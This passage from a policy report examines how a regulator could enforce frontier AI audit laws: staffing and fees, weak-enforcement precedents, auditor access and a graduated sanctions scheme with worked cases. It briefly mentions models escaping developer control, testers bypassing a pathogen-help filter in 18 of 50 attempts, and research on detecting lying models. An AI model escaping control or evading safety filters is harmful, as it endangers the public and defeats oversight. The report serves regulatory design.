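That work takes about 11 specialists. If incident reports, tip-offs and new releases take another 560 days, the number rises to 14. If every two specialists also need one colleague for management, security, computing and hiring, the regulator needs 21 people. It needs about 32 if checks take twice as long and developers contest four orders a year.

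The timing of the reports affects how many staff the regulator needs as much as their number does. Reading, checking and deciding on each report takes 105 working days of staff time. If all six developers report in the same week and officials have 15 working days to respond, the regulator needs 42 specialists at once. If one report arrives each month, it needs seven. Staggering the audit dates costs nothing, but the regulator would lose this saving if the law started every developer's six-month cycle on the same day.

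At $300,000 per person, including overheads, 21 people cost $6.3 million a year. Adding $500,000 of computing power for each report brings the total to $12.3 million.

### What regulators have now

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). A New York Times article from late September, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), puts the number at about 40 and reports that limited staff and budget have hampered enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Office's evaluation and compliance units together have 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. A panel of 60 outside experts supports both units.

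Thirty-six people would be plenty for the invented regulator. But the AI Office supervises more than six developers, and the AI Act gives it no audit reports to read, so its staff have to examine models themselves or hire someone to do it. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The US government has much less. Congress gave CAISI, the federal testing body, $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the figure at $11.0 million and shows a request for $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. Even $11.0 million is less than the invented regulator would spend on 12 reports, and CAISI also has to study Chinese models and work on standards.

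CAISI lacks stable leadership as well as money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that officials will tone down its findings to please the industry.

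The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded of these bodies. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. The government allocated it £240 million for 2026/27 to 2029/30, or about £60 million a year if spread evenly. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). However, the institute isn't a regulator, so its staff can test a model but don't issue orders or defend them in court.

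US states are assigning oversight to offices with very different experience. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from developers, has $3 billion and 1,914 positions in the governor's budget for 2026-27, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. Most of that pays for disaster response and grants, so the totals are little guide to how many people there can interpret a report on an escaped model. Illinois, the only one of the three states to require audits, will also use its emergency management agency. New York requires no audits but is setting up a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the law, write rules and publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

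The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* explains why this matters for all three states. California's law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to verify their claims. If those bodies can't do so, the state has to take the claims on trust. Ziosi and the other contributors call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

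### Charging developers for their own supervision

Illinois lets its emergency management agency charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of administering the law, as Levi and colleagues explain. New York will also fund its office through fees. If "pro rata" means equal shares, each developer would pay about $2 million of the invented regulator's $12.3 million cost. That is less than an hour's revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but a company with $600 million would pay 33 times as large a share of its revenue. Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue or AI spending would be fairer.

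With fees, the companies that create the risk pay for monitoring it, and a legislature can't weaken the law just by leaving the agency's funding out of the budget. Illinois developers have to register from January 2027, a year before the audits begin, so the agency could use the first fees to hire staff before the first report arrives.

A regulator funded by the companies it supervises risks becoming dependent on them. If one of six developers pays a sixth of the budget, officials who shut it down may reduce the money available for their own salaries. Lawmakers can reduce this conflict of interest by setting the total budget before dividing it among developers, so that the remaining developers cover any shortfall, and by letting the regulator keep a reserve.

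Fees may also fail to cover litigation, the most expensive job. The Illinois agency can recover the cost of administering the act, but the attorney general brings the lawsuits, and a developer could argue that litigation isn't administration. In the invented case, court work takes more than a third of the time spent on reports.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest platforms a fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Several AI developers would also pay nothing under this formula. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. A state that leaves its fee formula vague would probably face similar lawsuits.

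Companies that pay for supervision tend to ask for something in return. Drug makers have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in exchange the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. Agency officials disputed the data. Even so, an AI law should set the regulator's deadlines rather than leave them to a negotiation over fees.

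### What weak enforcement looks like

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, under which few employers posted their audits, is the closest example of an AI audit law with a weak enforcer. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to Braidwood, who heads a firm that sells AI compliance products.

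The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two. One reason for so few may be that rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part. Another is that 75% of calls to 311, the city's helpline, about the tools went to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

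The last comparison is the most worrying for frontier AI, because the department had already done the work and apparently missed most of the cases. If all 17 were real, it caught about 6% of them. Suppose an AI regulator brought a case on only 6% of the breaches its auditors found, instead of half as in the early-launch example. The chance of a fine would fall from 20% to 2.4%, and the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to cancel out a $100 million gain. That is nearly seven times the developer's maximum fine under a 3% ceiling.

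More inspections alone may not help much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, the Indian state where they had also tested new rules for auditors. In an experiment covering 960 plants, the regulator roughly doubled inspections at about half, chosen at random, and had to assign the extra visits at random too. These plants complied only slightly more often than the rest.

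The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's behaviour, and calculated that an inspection assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Officials already concentrated on suspected offenders. Half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest could get ten. But officials had poor information about pollution, and the model suggests that better monitoring would have cut emissions further.

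An AI regulator with six developers can visit all of them, but it still has to choose which claims to check. The Indian results suggest letting experienced staff pick the claims that look weakest, and funding better information before paying for more visits. The regulator would also continue random re-audits to test the auditors.

### Cases that outlast the models

*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, the company would release about 15 models between six-monthly assessments, and about 47 in the 19 months that the European Commission took to fine Temu. No regulator could open a full case on each release, though the pace may not last and models from one family probably share many of their weaknesses.

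A quick sorting step is more realistic. When a developer announces a new version, one or two specialists could decide within days whether the latest audit still applies. If six developers each released 30 models a year and each decision took two days of work, the decisions would take 360 days of work a year, which fits within the 560 days the hypothetical regulator has set aside for them.

The regulator also needs someone to tell it when an incident happens. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that Europe had learned of the attack on Hugging Face "from a corporate blog". A duty to report within 72 hours, as in Illinois and New York, might have sped up that discovery where extra staff would not, provided the law covered incidents in which nobody was hurt.

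Officials can also be slow when they have plenty of information. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had been too inclined to gather more evidence before acting. A frontier AI regulator could avoid this by letting a named official order routine corrections without anyone else's approval, and by requiring that official to explain in writing why any serious finding has gone without a response for, say, 30 days.

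### Finding and equipping the auditors

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't assess a role that none of them has the expertise for. If each audit takes 10 specialists 60 working days, 12 audits a year need 36 full-time specialists. Regulators, audit firms and developers all want to hire these people, and developers can usually pay the most.

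Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that early recruits to the AI Office's safety unit came from Google and the UK AI Security Institute, so some of the office's new staff came from another public body. The office's lead scientific adviser post stayed empty for months after applications closed, though the Commission has since filled it. Experts also change jobs quickly. For example, one contributor to the Carnegie report now works for California's emergency office, another works for Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

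Lawmakers could exempt these jobs from normal public pay scales and let the regulator hire people for fixed terms of a few years. A ban on working for developers afterwards would protect independence but put off many good candidates. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year ban, with pay, that covers only the developers a person has examined.

Experts also need access to the model, and some kinds of access matter more than others. Goyal and colleagues measured how well a simulated auditor performed as they varied its access to the model's internal calculations, the number of questions it could ask and the size of its own detection program. They tried three tasks:

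- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and a larger program helped more than deeper access.
- To detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, access to the internal calculations was decisive.
- To detect lies by a language model, a limited amount of internal access was crucial, and the other two resources helped modestly.

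A developer that refuses deep access could therefore offer more data as a fair substitute in some audits, but not where the auditor suspects it of manipulating the evidence. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers trained, so the exact trade-offs may differ for frontier models.

Tests of dangerous abilities can also need a lot of computing power, because a model that fails at a cyberattack on a small budget may succeed with a larger budget. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that lower-budget tests can underestimate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Every audit report should state how much computing power the auditor used, so that readers can judge whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because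 the test used too little computing power.

A regulator could get computing power most cheaply from the developer, but the developer could then decide how much testing to support. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. That may be harmless for a research laboratory, but a regulator should have a legal right to a set amount of testing on the developer's computers, and enough money to repeat the most important tests elsewhere if security allows.

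### Government examiners, private auditors or both

If government examiners did all 12 audits themselves, the hypothetical regulator would no longer have to read and check private reports, but it would need about 67 people instead of 21. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit a technical team of that size. Government examiners don't depend on AI companies for business, and they can use classified information about weapons that private firms may never see. The SAFE AI Act draft relies on government examiners working inside the companies.

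However, CAISI's experience shows how exposed a public body can be to political pressure. A president who wants fewer adverse findings can dismiss the director or cut the budget, which weakens every audit in the country at once. Public examiners also need someone to check their work, and a regulator may be reluctant to admit that its own staff missed a dangerous fault.

Licensed private auditors can pay higher salaries and expand faster than a regulator can, and one bad appointment affects only one firm. But they depend on the developers unless someone else chooses and pays them. A government that relies on them completely will also lose the ability to judge their work, and would have to accept their test results because nobody on its staff could design a better test.

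Splitting the work between private auditors and a public team is the most sensible choice for now. Private auditors would carry out the full audits; the regulator would assign them and a central fund would pay them. A permanent public team of about 20 would check the auditors' most important claims, run the tests that need classified knowledge, and make every decision that binds a developer. This team has to be in place before the first reports arrive, so if audits begin in 2028, the law needs to fund hiring in 2027.

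The main weakness of a mixed system is that each side may rely on the other. An auditor might skip a difficult test because it assumes the government will run it, while officials assume the auditor already has. Before each audit, the regulator should therefore publish a list of the tests each side will run. For the developer with the quiz, the list would show who must test whether the model can break into a real network.

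## Combining the sanctions into one graduated scheme

A regulator with enough staff still has to decide which sanction to try first and when to move to a heavier one. In the best-known approach, set out in *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), officials start with persuasion, escalate only if the company doesn't respond, and ease off once it complies.

### Why start with persuasion

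Ayres and Braithwaite picture the sanctions as a pyramid. In one example, persuasion is at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. Most cases should end near the base.

Persuasion costs less than going to court, and it avoids insulting managers who already want to obey the law. It can also produce better evidence, including the staff tips that a frontier AI regulator will need. Braithwaite, who studied nursing homes and coal mines, found that staff gave useful tips to inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders but told tough enforcers little.

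Some companies will exploit a gentle regulator. Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20% of companies would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was credible.

The regulator therefore needs a severe sanction in reserve, with milder ones below it. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, the station knows that officials won't do so for an ordinary fault. Penalties also have to keep rising, because a company that faces a flat penalty can gain by negotiating for months and complying late.

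The evidence for the whole approach is weaker than its influence suggests. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group, which Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns", that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The study couldn't measure whether those agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, which found that combinations of measures deterred offences more reliably than single measures. This supports using several sanctions together but doesn't establish the best order in which to apply them.

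### When the first failure may be a catastrophe

Starting with mild sanctions assumes that the regulator will get another chance to act. A warning letter would come too late if the developer's model had already helped someone release an engineered disease. In *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) reject gradual escalation where there is a serious risk of imminent, irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) agree that such risks may call for the higher sanctions immediately.

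Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, defends starting with dialogue even when a nuclear operator's violations put thousands of lives at risk. But he would let officials make exceptions for compelling reasons, and an imminent catastrophe is surely one. The two sides can therefore agree that regulators should skip the lower steps when danger is imminent.

The regulator and the developer may still disagree about a danger that is grave but uncertain. The best response then is a short hold, a temporary stop order that applies only to a planned release. It makes persuasion much safer because the two sides can discuss the problem before the public gets the model.

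Baldwin and Black also raise the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that responsive regulation rewards cooperation and neglects harm. A cooperative company that causes widespread damage may be treated more leniently than an uncooperative one that commits a trivial fault. Lawmakers can reduce this unfairness by basing the regulator's first response on the type of violation and later responses on the company's conduct.

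Many regimes also lack the middle steps. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes that under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. The Commerce Department would hear about a model that had escaped its developer's control but would have no clear power to order an ordinary correction. The heaviest penalties, which according to PolicyRisk include up to 10 years in prison, would apply only to breaches of an emergency order.

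Finally, some companies fail because they don't know how to comply. Braithwaite's example is a nuclear plant manager who lacks the necessary engineering knowledge and has to leave the job, because penalizing him won't teach him engineering. A frontier developer may likewise be unable to build a safeguard that works. In that case the regulator should restrict the model instead of continuing to raise the fine.

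### A sample scheme

The scheme below assumes that the regulator assigns the auditors, that a small public team checks their main claims, and that developers give 30 days' notice of each major release. The daily penalty starts at 5% of average daily turnover and doubles every two weeks. Defying a hold or another stop order costs 20% of daily turnover per day. An enforcement panel of officials who took no part in the investigation decides on fines.

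| Trigger | First response | Deadline | Next step | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing audit report** | Public reminder | 14 days | Daily penalty | Case officer | Court; the penalty keeps running |
| **Refusal of access** | Order to open and preserve named files | 7 days | Daily penalty, and a hold on any release the files concern | Case officer; head of the regulator for the hold | A judge reads the disputed files and rules within 14 days; the penalty keeps running |
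| **False statement** | Order to correct it in public | 7 days | Fine of up to 3% of turnover if the correction is late or staff knew the statement was false | Enforcement panel | Court |
| **Departure from the framework** | Order to do what the framework promised and repay any profit from the breach | 30 days | Fine of up to five times that profit | Enforcement panel | Court |
| **Inadequate safeguards** | Order to make a specific correction, with a 30-day hold if the danger justifies the delay | 30 days | Penalties for a missed correction; a new finding to renew the hold | Head of the regulator | Hearing within 10 days; the hold stays in force |
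| **Missed correction** | Daily penalty | Starts the next day | After 60 days, a ban on releasing any new frontier model | Case officer; head of the regulator for the ban | Court; the order stays in force |
| **Imminent danger** | Stop order that can cover internal use | Immediately, for up to 45 days | Final order for 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Head of the regulator | Hearing within 10 days; the order stays in force |

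Every entry is a judgement. Nobody has tested this combination of sanctions and deadlines, and there is a reasonable case for several alternatives.

The two-week grace period for missing reports is based on a judgement that most late reports have innocent causes. An immediate penalty would be simpler and would stop developers from treating the grace period as part of the deadline.

The scheme penalizes developers for refusing access to files even if the files turn out to be harmless. Lawmakers who worry more about trade secrets could suspend the penalty until the judge rules, but every developer would then have a reason to ask for a ruling.

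There is no penalty for correcting a false statement that was an honest mistake, so staff have no reason to hide the mistake. The case for fining false statements immediately is that investors and customers may already have relied on them, and regulators will struggle to prove what staff knew.

**Departure from the framework.** Making a developer repay its profit from a breach is too weak a penalty to deter breaches that auditors often miss. The scheme still uses this penalty for a first breach because heavy fines for broken promises encourage developers to promise less. That risk is smaller if lawmakers set strict minimum requirements for frameworks, so they could then impose the full fine for a first breach.

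**Inadequate safeguards.** Under the scheme, the regulator orders a correction before imposing any fine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that regulators find stringent penalties for isolated failures hard to justify, because even a good governance system only reduces risk. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes the opposite approach, in which regulators enforced new energy efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew how companies behaved. That could suit the first years of an audit law, when developers are testing how serious the regulator is.

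After a developer misses a correction deadline, waiting sixty days before imposing a general ban gives the penalties time to work. A shorter wait would make the threat of a ban more credible to a developer that expects to outlast the regulator, but a ban also harms customers who are waiting for safe models.

When danger is imminent, one official can order a model stopped within hours. Requiring a second official's signature would better protect developers from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but could delay urgent action if that official is away or disagrees.

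Orders and penalties also stay in force during appeals. Suspending them would be fairer to developers that win, since they can't recover lost sales. The scheme would refund their penalties with interest, but this would only partly compensate them.

### First case: the developer withholds its test logs

The invented developer has annual turnover of $20 billion, so its daily penalty starts at about $2.7 million. It plans to release a model on 1 May that will earn it $3.3 million a day in profit.

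- **3 April:** The auditor asks for the logs of the model's cyberattack tests. The developer calls them trade secrets and offers a summary.
- **10 April:** The auditor reports the refusal. A case officer orders the developer to open the logs at its own offices by 17 April and to delete nothing.
- **17 April:** The developer refuses again and asks a judge to protect the logs.
- **18 April:** The daily penalty starts, and the head of the regulator puts a hold on the release.
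- **1 May:** The judge rules that the auditor may read everything but copy nothing. The developer now owes $37.8 million for 14 days.
- **2 May:** The penalty doubles to $5.4 million a day. The developer argues about the seating arrangements and the auditor's laptop for another week, which costs another $37.8 million.
- **9 May:** The developer opens the logs.
- **19 May:** The auditor finishes reading and finds nothing wrong, so the regulator lifts the hold.

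The developer has paid $75.6 million in penalties and lost about $60 million in profit from an 18-day delay to protect logs that contained no fault. The penalties should stand, though they may look harsh, because if clean logs cancelled them, a developer with nothing to hide could refuse without penalty and make refusals look normal.

The doubling matters if the logs do contain evidence of a serious offence, because hiding it would soon cost the developer more than admitting the offence. If the developer kept refusing, its total penalty would reach $567 million after eight weeks and pass $600 million, the maximum fine for a false statement, on 13 June.

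None of this helps if the developer never kept proper logs. Germer (2026) warns in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The law should therefore require developers to record each test as they run it, and it should treat a missing log as a refusal of access. Because a developer can't provide a log that doesn't exist, the penalty should stop once the developer has repeated the test with the auditor watching.

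### Second case: weak safeguards two weeks before launch

On 21 August the same developer gives notice that it will release another model on 20 September. On 6 September the auditor reports that in 18 of 50 attempts, testers got past the filter meant to block help with making dangerous pathogens. The auditor rates the possible harm as grave and estimates a 30% chance that the model could give a novice substantial help.

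This is probably not enough to prove imminent danger, but the head of the regulator only has to decide whether a hold is worth its cost. Suppose that, if the model can help a novice, there is a 10% chance that someone will use it to cause $10 billion of harm before the developer repairs the filter. The chance of that harm is then 30% × 10%, or 3%, and the expected harm is $300 million. A 30-day hold from 8 September would delay the launch by 18 days, which would cost the developer and its customers about $100 million if delay costs them $167 million a month.

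The 10% is little more than a guess, but the hold would still be worthwhile at 4%, where the expected harm would be $120 million.

On 8 September, after the public team has reproduced several of the bypasses, the head of the regulator orders the hold. The order will end if a new team of testers, given 40 hours, can't get useful help with any of five named tasks, so the developer doesn't need an unbreakable filter. The developer asks for a hearing on 10 September and loses on 18 September.

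The developer adds a second filter on 28 September, the new testers fail to get past it by 5 October, and the regulator lifts the hold the next day. The launch is 16 days late, which costs the developer and its customers about $89 million. The developer pays no fine because it corrected the problem on time.

If the developer had launched on 20 September anyway, it would have owed about $11 million a day, more than three times its profit from the model, and the regulator could have asked a court to enforce the hold. If the public team had instead found evidence that someone was already using a leaked copy to make a pathogen, the regulator would have skipped the hold and issued a stop order immediately, although no order could have stopped the use of the leaked copy.

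### Where the scheme could stall

The second case depends on the public team reproducing a biological finding in two days. If the only qualified specialist is on holiday, the head of the regulator has to act on the auditor's word or let the deadline pass. The regulator could arrange in advance to borrow specialists from other agencies.

Regulators also stall even when they have enough staff. Baldwin and Black list several reasons, including fear of political consequences, lack of public support, and reluctance to begin escalating without enough evidence for the highest sanction. In England, fisheries inspectors sometimes issued a written warning only if their evidence was likely to stand up in court, which defeats the purpose of a milder step. An AI law should specify that a correction order needs less proof than a fine.

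Renewing a hold is another weak point. If the second filter had failed, the regulator would have needed a new finding by 8 October, while customers complained and the developer promised a solution the following week. Officials may be tempted to let the hold lapse without deciding that the model is safe. The law should make them publish their reasons whether they renew the hold or let it lapse.

Regulators may also give a developer conflicting instructions. If the EU's AI Office, the Illinois attorney general and the US Commerce Department each asked for different corrections to the same fault, the developer could follow whichever request was least demanding. It would help if the regulators agreed on a single list of corrections, although each would have to keep its own power to act.

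A regulator that deals with the same six companies for years may become too friendly with them. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions which build cooperation also encourage capture, in which officials come to serve the industry. To counter this, they would give public interest groups a full part in enforcement. Critics reply that such groups may not represent the public and could cause gridlock. A more modest version would let one or two security-cleared outsiders read the regulator's decisions and publish objections.

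Relying on industry to supervise itself first can also waste years. After a near meltdown at a US nuclear plant, the industry set up a body to raise safety standards. Gunningham and Sinclair consider it one of the most effective schemes of its kind. But it failed for five years to change some plants before it turned to the government regulator, which could shut them down. The White House accord on frontier AI has no such regulator behind it.

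### Judging an existing regime

Someone assessing a law that is already in force can start with these questions:

- Does every trigger lead to a decision by a named official, with a date?
- Can the regulator order an ordinary correction without proving that a catastrophe is near?
- Will officials see the audit before the release, and can they act on models that the company only uses internally?
- Does ignoring an order always cost the developer more than obeying it?
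- Who chooses and pays the auditor?
- Does an order stay in force during an appeal, and how soon must a court rule?
- Who checks that the developer made the correction?
- Has anyone tested the power to stop a model?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". A regulator can test it with a drill in which the developer shuts down a model on a separate system while an independent observer times the shutdown.

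Four warning signs suggest that a regime is failing, though most of them can have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors report no adverse findings for years** | Developers are complying | Have different auditors repeat a random sample of the work |
| **Findings cluster just below the severest grade** | Most faults really are moderate | Ask outside experts to grade the evidence without seeing the original grade |
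| **The regulator never uses its sanctions** | Developers give way at the first warning | Count how many decisions developers changed after a challenge |
| **Nobody checks corrections** | Perhaps the corrections are only paperwork | Retest some of the faults that developers say they have fixed |

Unused sanctions are the hardest sign to interpret, because the regulator may be like Australia's "benign big guns" or may have given up. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a regulator's challenge is more informative than the number of models it has stopped. If a regulator has never stopped a model but can name ten releases that developers delayed or altered after its questions, its threat is probably working. If it can't name any, developers have probably learned that they can ignore it.
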